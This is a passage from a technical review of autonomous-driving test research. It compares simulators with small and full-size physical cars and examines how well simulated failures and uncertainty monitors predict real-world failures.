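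The best pair of simulators depended on the driving policy. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 99 percent of DAVE-2's failures were valid. Stocco reports 62 percent for BeamNG alone and 46 percent for Donkey Car alone. For TCP, a policy that combines the camera image with planned waypoints, about 25 percent of failures were valid with the same pair and 80 percent with BeamNG and Udacity. A developer testing a new policy wouldn't know in advance which pair to use.

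The 99 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from reruns in Udacity. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suspect that the weak steering of Udacity's car explains both the tool's many failures of its own and its apparent reliability as a check. A simulator in which cars leave the road easily will confirm most failures, whatever caused them. The policies did complete 16 gentler roads in every simulator, so they don't fail on every road in Udacity. To measure how easily Udacity confirms failures, researchers would also have to rerun difficult roads that the policy had passed, as Borg and colleagues did with the scenarios in which PeVi worked.

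Searching in two simulators mainly reduces false leads and doesn't always find more valid failures. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching in the best pair of simulators.

### Predicting when simulators will agree

The MultiSim researchers trained a classifier to predict, before running a test, whether simulators would disagree on its result. Using the angles and lengths of road segments, it distinguished agreements from disagreements with a ROC-AUC of 0.89 for DAVE-2, 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.86 for TCP. The predicted disagreements lay mostly between the roads that a policy handled well and those on which it failed, where a small difference in physics, or chance, is most likely to change the result.

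Skipping roads with a high predicted chance of disagreement raised the share of valid failures for TCP from 26 to 44 percent. For DAVE-2, the share fell from 98.5 to 92.9 percent, although the search found slightly more valid failures in total.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a fast simulator and a slower, more detailed one. It tests two systems that research groups also use on full-size vehicles: Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, which plans the car's path. The fast simulators simplify vehicle motion and, for Autoware Mini, supply the exact positions of obstacles instead of simulated sensor data, which makes them 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

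Both simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these drives passed in both, and only 1.7 percent of all scenarios failed in both. When failures are rare, agreement can be high even if the failures are unrelated. If failures occurred independently on a random 10 percent of roads in each simulator, the results would still match on 82 percent of roads. A better measure is the share of failures in the more computationally demanding simulator that also occurred in the other, which was only 11 to 25 percent.

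SimFusion uses a classifier to predict whether a faster and a slower simulator will agree, based on scenario settings such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. If the classifier is more than 80 percent confident that they will agree, SimFusion runs the scenario in the faster simulator. Otherwise, it uses the slower one. In the same amount of search time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the slower simulator. The search time excludes collecting training data, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

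The classifier is weaker than its published scores make it look. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 and 0.86 in the two Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If agreement is the class these scores measure, a program that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. But the classifier seems to have learned something useful, because SimFusion found 17 to 22 percent more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random.

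The classifier also did worse on scenarios unlike those it learned from. Its recall fell from 0.97 on the original data to 0.72 in a small check during the emergency-braking search, which had moved towards dangerous scenarios. The researchers also took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator and had not been run in the more compute-intensive one. When they reran the sample in the second simulator, 16 to 20 percent failed.

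### Do the same disturbances do the most harm?

Researchers can use the tool PerturbationDrive to compare simulators under identical image disturbances (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026). The tool alters each camera image before it reaches the policy, for example by adding blur, fog or false colours. The same code produces the disturbance in every simulator, so differences in how simulators draw fog don't affect the comparison.

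The most harmful disturbance differed between the two simulators that Stocco compares, Udacity and a digital twin of a small car. It was false colour in one and phase scrambling, which disrupts the spatial structure of the image, in the other. The worst disturbance cut the success rate by 54 percent in one simulator and by 76 percent in the other. A failure predictor tuned to the worst disturbance in one simulator would therefore not be tuned to the worst one in the other.

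The full order of disturbances, from most to least harmful, could still be similar in both simulators. Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 disturbances by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving, at five intensities on ten roads. But they combined the results from Udacity and Donkey Car into one ranking, so we can't use it to compare the order in the two simulators.

### When agreement misleads

Two simulators can agree because they share an error, so more frequent agreement doesn't always mean their shared verdicts are more reliable. Suppose each simulator is wrong on 20 percent of roads about whether the real car fails. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of roads, and 6 percent of those shared verdicts are wrong. If they are both wrong on 15 percent of roads, they agree on 90 percent, but 17 percent of the shared verdicts are wrong.

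The design of the lane-keeping studies made shared errors more likely. All three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass, without traffic, and the policies had been trained on images from all of them. This makes results easier to compare, but the tests can't reveal problems that all three simulators leave out, such as water on the lens. They also don't show how a policy performs in a simulator it wasn't trained on. TCP was originally trained in CARLA, and that version failed consistently in all three simulators until the researchers retrained it. Those failures would have matched almost perfectly across the simulators, but they were caused by the change of simulator, not by difficult roads.

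Two simulators can also agree that a test fails even though the car fails in different places. The siblings method compares failure rates for groups of similar roads, so it could count the simulators as agreeing when the car leaves the road at the second bend in BeamNG and at the fourth in the twin. That difference matters for a runtime predictor, which has to warn seconds before one particular failure.

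None of these studies reports a predictor's scores from the same roads in two simulators. The scores could differ between simulators even if the car drives the same way. For instance, an autoencoder trained on BeamNG images would probably reconstruct every Udacity image badly, so SelfOracle might raise alarms throughout a safe drive if its threshold weren't changed. The predictive uncertainty of a policy trained in both simulators might change less. Researchers could test this by logging reconstruction error and uncertainty on the roads that Biagiola and colleagues ran in three simulators.

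## Can uncertainty measured in simulation predict the failures of a small physical car?

Uncertainty measured in simulation has predicted some of a physical car's failures. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a small physical car and its digital twin, and recorded the driving policies' predictive uncertainty in both. The simulated car passed 86 tests with altered camera images, but the physical car failed 25 of them. High uncertainty in the simulated run flagged 21 of those 25 failures. However, the physical car passed half of the flagged tests, and nearly all the evidence comes from one of three policies.

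This was the first study to compare whole drives in simulation and on a physical electric car, and such comparisons are still rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Only nine used small vehicles or robots, and only eight reported how often a system passed, failed or disengaged.

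### One track, built twice

The physical car was a 1:16-scale Donkey Car with a camera and a small onboard computer. Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024) put its price at about $350 in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*. They describe such cars as tools for teaching and affordable research, not mainly for transferring techniques to full-size vehicles.

The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with four bends and no traffic. At the car's top speed of 5 km/h, a lap takes about eight seconds. To build the twin, Stocco and colleagues imported a photograph of the track into a game engine. They gave the simulated camera the same lens, height and frame rate as the real one, and calibrated the physical car's steering so that its wheels turned by the same angles as the simulated car's.

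The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. A person drove 30 laps in simulation and 30 in the real world, and the researchers trained each network separately on each set. All six policies completed 50 laps without leaving the road. Each comparison therefore involves two policies that share a design but learned from different images. When they behave differently, the cause could be the images, the car's mechanics or the training. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which later added mixed-reality tests, likewise criticizes small-robot studies in general for documenting the gap without isolating its causes.

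The simulator records how far the car is from the centre of the road, but the physical car records only images, steering and throttle. To estimate the physical car's position, the researchers first made simulated images look like photographs of the real track using CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from one style to another without matched pairs. They then trained a second network to estimate position from the translated images, using the exact positions recorded by the simulator as labels. On 6,638 photographs taken with the car placed by hand at five positions across the road, the second network's mean error was 2.34 centimetres, less than 5 percent of the road's width.

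The estimate is less useful at the edge of the road. The outermost training positions were about 2.6 centimetres from the edge, and the average error there was 2.5 to 3 centimetres. The network can't reliably distinguish a car just inside the edge from one just outside it, so the study may have misclassified some brief departures.

### Steering carried over, but position and uncertainty did not

In normal driving, the steering angles on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable from those in simulation. Biagiola and colleagues later cited this result to justify using the Donkey Car simulator as a digital twin. However, the comparison is a weak test of similarity because it covers only how often each angle occurred, not where on the track.

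The cars' positions on the road did differ for all three networks. The physical car's path was less smooth, with sharper and more frequent corrections. The researchers suggest this is because real images are noisier and the physical car's mechanical parts respond with a delay that the simulator leaves out.

The researchers measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 64 repeated computations per image in simulation and 16 on the car. Uncertainty was higher on the physical car for all three networks, but the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. Using fewer repetitions on the car makes each measurement noisier but shouldn't raise the average.

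An alarm threshold set in simulation would therefore work better for some networks than for others. A difference is conventionally called "large" if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations would raise a 5 percent false positive rate to about 20 percent, while the rate for DAVE-2 would barely change.

### Failures under altered images

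None of the policies failed in normal conditions, so the researchers altered the camera images before the policy received them. They used 19 types of *corruption*, such as blur, noise and added fog, each at five levels of severity. With three networks, this gave 285 settings. Another 36 settings used deliberately misleading images. Each setting was run for one lap in simulation and one with the physical car, for a total of 642 runs.

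The table adds up the results for the three networks. Runs that appear in neither column left the road briefly but recovered.

| Corruption | Settings | Passed, simulation | Passed, physical | Left the track for good, simulation | Left the track for good, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 | 21 | 36 |
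| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 | 152 | 191 |

The physical car failed slightly more often than the simulated car, in 206 settings against 197, but its failures were more severe. It left the track for good in 39 more settings, and blur and lighting changes account for 36 of these. With the other three kinds of corruption, the physical car passed slightly more often.

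Stocco and colleagues also gave each run a severity score. A pass scores 0, a brief departure scores between 2 and 6, and a permanent one scores between 11 and 15. Earlier departures score higher. Two failures match only if they are of the same type and occur in the same fifth of the track, so this test is stricter than checking whether both cars passed or both failed. The physical and simulated cars' scores matched in 165 of the 285 settings, or 58 percent. The physical car scored worse in 76 settings and the simulated car in 44.

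Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that studies should publish the full table of passes and failures in simulation and in the real world, because passing only in simulation has different consequences from passing only in the real world. *Mind the Gap!* has no such table, but its other counts are enough to reconstruct one closely. Those counts give either 88 or 86 settings that passed in simulation, and the reconstruction below uses 86.

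| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | 18 | 181 |

The physical car failed in 91 percent of the settings that failed in simulation and 29 percent of those that passed. The simulator is therefore useful, but its failures predict the physical result more reliably than its passes do. Each setting ran only once in simulation and once on the physical car, so chance may explain some of the disagreements.

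A recent study found a similar pattern in a different robot, a mobile robot called the LeoRover. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) added small patches of noise to the robot's camera images and repeated a sample of their simulated tests on the physical machine. Of the failures predicted by simulation, 95 percent occurred on the real robot. But simulation predicted only 67 percent of the real robot's failures, compared with about 88 percent in the Donkey Car tests. The times at which the simulated and physical robots failed had a correlation of 0.617, so simulation also gave some indication of when a failure would happen.

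### Images designed to mislead the policy

*Adversarial images* contain small changes designed to make a network make mistakes. Stocco and colleagues computed a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side and added it to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a bend.

These images did more harm in simulation than on the physical car in 16 of the 36 settings, and the reverse never happened. The simulated car failed in 32 settings and the physical car in 22. With Chauffeur, the physical car completed every lap, while the simulated car failed on eight of twelve. The researchers suggest that noise in real images disrupts the pattern.

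They conclude that developers can test for such attacks in simulation alone. In these tests, simulation missed none of the physical car's failures, but 10 of the 32 simulated failures did not occur on the car. The conclusion is also based on only one method of attack, and a pattern designed to survive camera noise might work better on a real car.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Physical tests take time, so a developer wants to know which simulated passes to check on the physical car. The researchers tried to predict this from the uncertainty measured in simulation. For each network, they averaged the uncertainty over each lap and found the median among the settings that had passed in simulation. They then counted how many physical failures they would have found by repeating only the settings above that median on the car.

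| Network | Passed in simulation | Failed on the physical car | Selected | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 37 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 30 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Epoch | 19 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 86 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 21 |

Uncertainty predicted 21 of the 25 failures (84 percent recall), and 21 of the 42 settings it flagged were failures (50 percent precision). Choosing 42 settings at random would catch about 12 failures, so uncertainty did considerably better than chance.

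This method works even though uncertainty is higher on the physical car, because it compares simulated runs only with one another. A monitor on the physical car couldn't avoid the problem this way, because it would have to compare the car's uncertainty with a fixed threshold.

The paper's summary understates how many severe failures the method missed. The "just 5% missed" it reports is 4 missed failures out of all 86 settings. The physical car left the track for good in only 21 of those settings, so the method missed 19 percent of the severe failures. It caught all four of the milder ones.

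The reported time saving of about 13 hours is also wrong. The method skips 44 physical runs, which would take 3 hours and 40 minutes at the stated five minutes each. Even all 86 runs would take a little over seven hours. The researchers seem to have multiplied five minutes by the percentages of runs saved for the three networks (51, 50 and 53) instead of by the numbers of runs. A median always splits the settings in half, so skipping about half of the runs isn't a finding in itself.

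### Mostly a result about one network

DAVE-2 provides most of the evidence. Its uncertainty predicted 14 of 16 failures with four false alarms, which would almost never happen by chance. Chauffeur's uncertainty predicted six of eight failures, but flagging 15 settings at random would do at least as well about 11 percent of the time. Epoch had only one failure. For all three networks together, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 65 to 94 percent. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats five severities of the same blur as independent tests.

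Simply repeating every blur or lighting setting that the simulated car passed might have worked as well as using uncertainty. There were 39 such settings. The number of passes in these groups fell so much on the physical car that it must have failed at least 21 of the 39. Repeating them all would have caught at least as many failures as uncertainty did, with three fewer runs. This comparison favours the simple rule, because we chose it knowing from the physical tests which corruptions caused trouble. But uncertainty may mainly have detected the type of image damage, and the study doesn't test whether it separates passes from failures within one type, such as blur.

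The researchers also chose the score and the threshold using the same tests on which they report the results. The median depends only on simulated runs, so they didn't fit it to the physical failures. However, they also considered steering angle and lateral position, and chose uncertainty because it was the only promising measure. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend comparing such methods with random selection on independent data. This study used only one track and one car, so following that recommendation would mean fixing the rule first, then testing it on another track or with another car.

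The method also makes one prediction for a whole test setting, not for each moment of a drive. An engineer can use it to decide that a lap with heavy blur deserves a physical test, but not to predict at which bend the car will leave the road. It therefore can't warn of a failure in advance during a drive or trigger a handover to a driver.

### The three seconds before a failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, a follow-up study on the same kind of car, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) looked at individual moments and asked whether a policy's steering errors on recorded images reveal the failures that occur when it drives. Testing a policy on recordings is called *model-level* testing, and it is much cheaper than *system-level* testing, in which the policy drives the car.

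The study replicates earlier work by Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020), who compared the two kinds of test in the PreScan simulator. In many of their drives, the car left its lane even though the network's average steering error was small. They attributed this to small errors accumulating when the network drives but not when it processes recordings.

Stocco and colleagues suspected that averaging over the whole drive had hidden large errors shortly before each failure, so they used only the last three seconds, or 63 images. For each image, they searched the human driver's recordings for the most similar view of the same part of the track and treated the human's steering angle as correct. An average error of at least 2.5 degrees counted as a predicted failure. They tested two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, again trained separately for each world.

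| World | Network | Failures detected | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulation | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical car | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

The same threshold caught 34 of 36 failures both in simulation and on the physical car, but false alarms rose from none in simulation to 9 out of 36 on the physical car. The researchers examined Autumn's four false alarms and found that the network drove differently from the human. In one case it steered more sharply through a bend, and in another it began to turn slightly earlier, but neither was dangerous.

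When the researchers instead averaged the error over whole simulated drives, as in the original study, they missed 20 of 36 failures. The short window seems to help a great deal, although they also changed how they found the correct steering angle. The selection method in *Mind the Gap!* averages uncertainty over a whole lap, so it could miss a brief peak before a difficult bend and might also benefit from a shorter window.

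The high agreement rates have the same weakness as many of the weather results. Every failure came from a lap with corrupted images and every safe stretch from a lap with normal ones, so detecting the corruption would have been enough to tell them apart. The safe examples also vary little, because all 18 for each network came from a single lap.

This method also couldn't run as a monitor on a moving car, because it needs a human's steering angles for the same track and selects the three seconds to examine only after the car has failed. The study does show that large steering errors often precede a failure on a physical car, so a monitor has something to detect. It doesn't test whether uncertainty rises in those same three seconds.

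### Learning from the physical runs

The median rule chooses all the physical tests in advance, so it can't make use of what the first few reveal. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, developed a method that updates its predictions after each run. It has three steps:

1. Simulate many settings, with and without random disturbances, and record which ones fail.
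2. Choose a few of the remaining settings, spread widely over the possible conditions, and run them on the physical machine. Use these results and the simulated failures to train a statistical model that predicts the risk of any setting.
3. Pick a setting that the model considers safe and that is far from those already tried. Run it, update the model and repeat until the budget for physical tests runs out.

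The last step looks for cases that the model wrongly predicted to be safe, the kind of error that *Mind the Gap!* found in 29 percent of simulated passes. On an F1-Tenth, a 1:10-scale racing car, the method predicted failures with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 36 percent for a predictor based on simulation alone. On a robot arm that pushes a block, the figures were 89 and 11 percent. Both simulation-only results are below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, possibly because the physical tests concentrated on settings that simulation had wrongly marked as safe.

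The racing car followed a preset line under a conventional controller, so these results don't show how well the method works for a network that steers from camera images. The method also predicts the outcome of a whole run and, like the median rule, gives no warning during a drive. But it could have helped with the Donkey Car tests. After a few failed laps with blurred or darkened images, a model that learned from them could have prioritized similar settings, regardless of their uncertainty in simulation.

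## What makes simulated and physical failures differ, and does it hold for full-size cars?

*Mind the Gap!* couldn't show whether images, mechanics or training made the simulated and physical cars fail differently. Later experiments on a similar small car changed one part at a time, and their results suggest that the difference comes mainly from the sensor data. A test with a full-size Volkswagen gave a consistent result, but it involved only nine drives. Other studies of full-size cars recorded few failures or didn't use a simulator.

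### Four ways to test one car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* distinguishes two possible causes. The *perception gap* is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The *actuation gap* is the difference in how the simulated and real cars respond to the same commands. To separate them, the researchers tested a Donkey Car in four ways:

- In full simulation, a computer simulates both the car and its sensor data.
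- In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives around a real room, but the driving system receives simulated images of what the car would see from its current position.
- In *mixed reality*, the car and its sensor data are real, but the computer adds virtual obstacles to the data.
- In fully real tests, nothing is simulated.

Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position about 100 times a second, so the simulator could draw each object from the right viewpoint. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing differs from full simulation only in how the car moves, and mixed reality differs from vehicle-in-the-loop testing only in the sensor data.

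The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network that had learned from 50 real laps to follow the lane and steer around obstacles. The modular system grouped the points from a depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path past them. The same DAVE-2 network drove in all four kinds of test, so training can't explain differences in its results.

The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

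| Scenario | System | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straights | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
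| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At the bend, the end-to-end system failed every time it received simulated images and never when it received real ones, whether the car was simulated or real. The modular system failed only when the car was real.

The unfamiliar room had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The end-to-end system drove well there in simulation but left the road in every real run. The researchers suspect that the simulator hid the difference between the rooms because its visuals did not change. The bend was the harder test in simulation but the unfamiliar room was harder in reality, so ranking the two tracks by simulated failures would have put them in the wrong order.

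Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. With the modular system, it also reproduced the collisions in the same place, although the car left the road at slightly different points. The match is close partly because most of each mixed image is a real photograph. The virtual obstacles were less accurate away from the centre of the view. With two obstacles placed side by side, the overlap between the virtual and real ones fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres, where 1 is perfect.

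These samples are very small. If the true failure rates were the same in simulation and reality, a split of 5 to 0 in five runs each would happen less than 1 percent of the time, but a split of 4 to 0 in eight runs each would happen about 8 percent of the time, and 3 to 0 in three runs each about 10 percent. The runs also repeat a few fixed layouts, so they provide little evidence about other roads.

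### Giving the planner the true obstacle positions

The modular system can be tested more directly because its planner works from a list of obstacle positions. The researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions. The system then completed all eight runs at the bend in simulation and all eight in reality. With the sensor, the real car had failed in four of eight runs.

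The planner and the car's mechanics were the same in both sets of real runs, so the failures must have depended on the obstacle information the planner received. The distance between the simulated and real paths also fell, from 1.37 metres with the sensor to 0.25 metres with the obstacles' true positions.

True positions remove sensor errors and also reveal obstacles that no sensor could see yet. The researchers say the real system failed because obstacles came into view late. But a late view can't be the whole explanation, since the simulated car never failed even though its sensor had the same resolution and camera geometry. The real sensor's noise probably made the late view more dangerous.

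The end-to-end network has no list of obstacles to replace, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test on it. Its failures with a real car and simulated images are a different kind of evidence of a perception problem.

The actuation gap was also large when the researchers measured it separately. Under the same steering commands, the real car turned left in a circle with a radius of 1.79 metres, while the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. The gap seems to have mattered little once the driving system was in control, probably because the system keeps correcting its course. Those corrections work only while the car can still respond, so the gap may matter more for a fast car on a slippery road.

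### Wrong labels in both directions

These results are a problem for any failure predictor trained on simulated failures. If a predictor for the end-to-end system were trained on the simulated runs at the bend, it would learn to warn about a manoeuvre that the real car completed every time. A predictor for the modular system would have no failures to learn from, although the real car failed half the time.

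No single correction would fix the labels. Treating the simulator as too strict would make them more accurate for the end-to-end system at the bend, but less accurate in the unfamiliar room, where the simulator missed all three of the same network's failures.

Monitors such as SelfOracle avoid this problem because they need no failure labels, but they depend on camera images, which differed most between simulation and reality.

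Mixed reality could provide better labels, because a real car can drive into a virtual obstacle without damage. The researchers suggest using it to reproduce crashes under controlled conditions and to train monitors. Mixed reality requires a real car and a system that tracks its position precisely, so producing failures this way costs more than in a simulator.

### A Volkswagen on a Munich street

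In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a full-size Volkswagen Passat. A DAVE-2 network steered the car at 20 km/h along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and let the same network drive there with two sets of images, one from CARLA's own graphics and one from *Gaussian splatting*, which builds a three-dimensional scene out of many small coloured blobs fitted to real photographs.

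The real car completed all three runs. In simulation, the network completed all three with the images based on photographs, but with CARLA's graphics it failed all three, after 20 to 23 percent of the route. CARLA simulated the car's motion in both cases, so the images made the difference. At the bend, the small car also had failures in simulation that didn't occur in reality.

This test shows that better images can remove false failures. It does not show that they preserve true ones, because the real car never failed, and a simulator that made every drive easy would have given the same result. The match was also far from exact, since with the photograph-based images the car was outside the corridor of the real drives for 67 percent of the route, by an average of about half a metre over that portion.

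### A hesitating pedestrian

Modular systems have also been tested on a full-size car, though not recently. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital twin of a Californian test track and simulated a Lincoln MKZ turning right while a pedestrian stepped into the road and hesitated. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that was then a year old.

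The researchers ran 1,294 simulated tests and counted a test as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They then repeated seven of the tests on the real track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs.

| Simulated result | Real runs | Unsafe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulated results clearly helped predict the physical ones. Simulated passes were more reliable than simulated failures, whereas the Donkey Car tests in *Mind the Gap!* showed the reverse. This difference doesn't show that simulators are more trustworthy for large cars, because the two studies chose their tests differently. Fremont and colleagues deliberately included tests that were safe by a wide margin.

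They also examined the six unsafe real runs and attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and driving on, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Only one, the sole collision, came from a failure to detect the pedestrian, so perception was not the main cause of danger here. But the study has no equivalent of the test with true obstacle positions, so its results don't explain why simulation and reality disagreed.

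Some of the disagreement arose because a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand, using a countdown, so its timing varied. To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator and ran each case five times. The average distance between real and simulated paths was still 0.9 to 1.4 metres. Repeated simulations differed from each other by an average of only 0.2 to 0.4 metres, so randomness in the simulation explains only a small part of the gap.

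They list hardware as another possible cause. The driving software ran on different hardware in the car and in the simulator, so its commands may have arrived at different times. The small-car experiment avoided this by using one workstation for all its tests. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that networks may also behave differently after engineers compress and convert them for a vehicle's more limited computer. An uncertainty score calculated from the original network might then no longer describe the one in the car.

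### Seventy-two disturbances on a public road

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested how disturbed sensor data affects a real car, a Volkswagen Passat, on what appears to be the same street as in *Cam2Sim*. They applied 72 disturbances, such as blur, fog, noise and missing laser points, first to a recorded drive and then to the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. A DAVE-2 network steered from the camera images, and the modular system Autoware Mini used the laser scanner.

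The study involved no simulator, so it can't show which simulated failures would recur on the road. It does show that full-size cars fail under many of the same kinds of disturbance as small ones. Of the 36 camera disturbances that the onboard computer could apply fast enough for live driving, at least 15 made the car fail at some severity, as did 16 of 20 laser scanner disturbances.

Results on the recordings predicted these failures poorly. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56. For the modular system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. A high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, barely changed the steering on the recording, but at full strength it made the car hit an obstacle after 96 percent of the route. None of the five camera settings with the largest errors on the recording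 was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road, but this means little because most settings seem to have had only one run, so many tied at a failure rate of 100 percent.

Artificial weather didn't always match real weather either. The camera system completed its route with the artificial raindrop effect at its highest severity, but the same network failed all three runs with real raindrops. Artificial glare made the car drift outwards in bends, while real glare ended in three collisions. The real-weather runs took place on other days and on a longer route, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a predictor tested on computer-drawn rain will work in real rain.

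A predictor's success also depends on how a failure develops. With part of the camera image blanked out, the car was on average 0.91 metres off its usual path in runs that failed and 0.75 metres off in runs that didn't. These figures exclude the last 5 metres before a failure, or about a second of driving, so a monitor could have detected the drift before then. With the high-pass filter, the figures were 0.80 and 0.83 metres, so the car's position gave no warning.

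In completed runs, the laser-based system detected at least 94 percent of nearby vehicles on average under every disturbance. But it sometimes stopped detecting vehicles for a few frames, and the researchers suspect that these gaps caused collisions. A monitor that tracks the average detection rate would probably miss the gaps, but one that tracks sudden disappearances might catch them.

The researchers also retrained the DAVE-2 network on disturbed images. The original network completed one of 12 runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, glare or raindrops, and the retrained one completed all 12. If used with the retrained network, a predictor trained on the original network's failures would warn about conditions that no longer caused failures.

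### Spinning a Mini

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied the *J-turn*, a manoeuvre in which the car's physics matter most. The car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards in the same direction of travel. Their learned controller follows a schedule of steering and pedal commands and doesn't use a camera, so the perception gap doesn't affect it.

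In CARLA, the controller succeeded in 195 of 1,152 trials, or 17 percent, compared with a reported 90 percent under the conditions it was developed in. The researchers then did two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper S in a car park, at a low speed where the simulation predicted success. Both succeeded. The table compares these two turns with the averages for simulated trials.

| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Simulated successes | Simulated failures |
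|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° | – |
| Peak turning rate | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s | 181°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² | 21.4 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° | 0.30° |

The real car turned by about the same angle as the simulated one. Its greatest *sideslip*, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves, was 88 degrees, compared with about 85 in simulation.

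Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the turning rate also carries over from simulation to the real car once it is corrected for speed, since a car turns faster on a given curve when it drives faster. The simulated runs they used for this comparison reached 12.8 metres per second and had a peak turning rate of 208 degrees per second, or about 16 degrees per metre travelled. The real car reached only 5.6 metres per second. If both real runs reached that speed, their peak turning rates were about 7 and 23 degrees per metre. The simulated value lies between these, but the real runs differ from each other by a factor of three, so they are weak evidence that the correction works.

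Sideways acceleration and roll didn't carry over at all. The simulated car accelerated sideways much harder than the real one but leaned far less, even though harder cornering should make a car lean more. The researchers suspect that CARLA's simulated suspension is too stiff.

Alarm thresholds set halfway between the averages for simulated successes and failures would fail on the real car. The threshold for sideways acceleration would be 19.2 m/s², which is more than tyres can produce on dry asphalt, so the alarm would never sound. The threshold for roll would be about 0.27 degrees, and that alarm would have sounded in both successful real runs.

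Some of the simulated failures may have no real counterpart. In 288 trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, and all 288 failed. The car was probably still settling on its suspension, which doesn't happen at the start of a real drive. A predictor trained on these trials could learn to recognise a problem that exists only in the simulator.

The definition of failure mattered too. An older scoring rule allowed a larger error in the final heading and included measurements taken after the manoeuvre had ended. Its results differed from those of the new rule on 191 trials. The setting with the highest success rate under the old rule, 54 percent, had no successes under the new one. A predictor trained on the old labels would have treated that setting as one of the safest.

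### What researchers have and haven't measured

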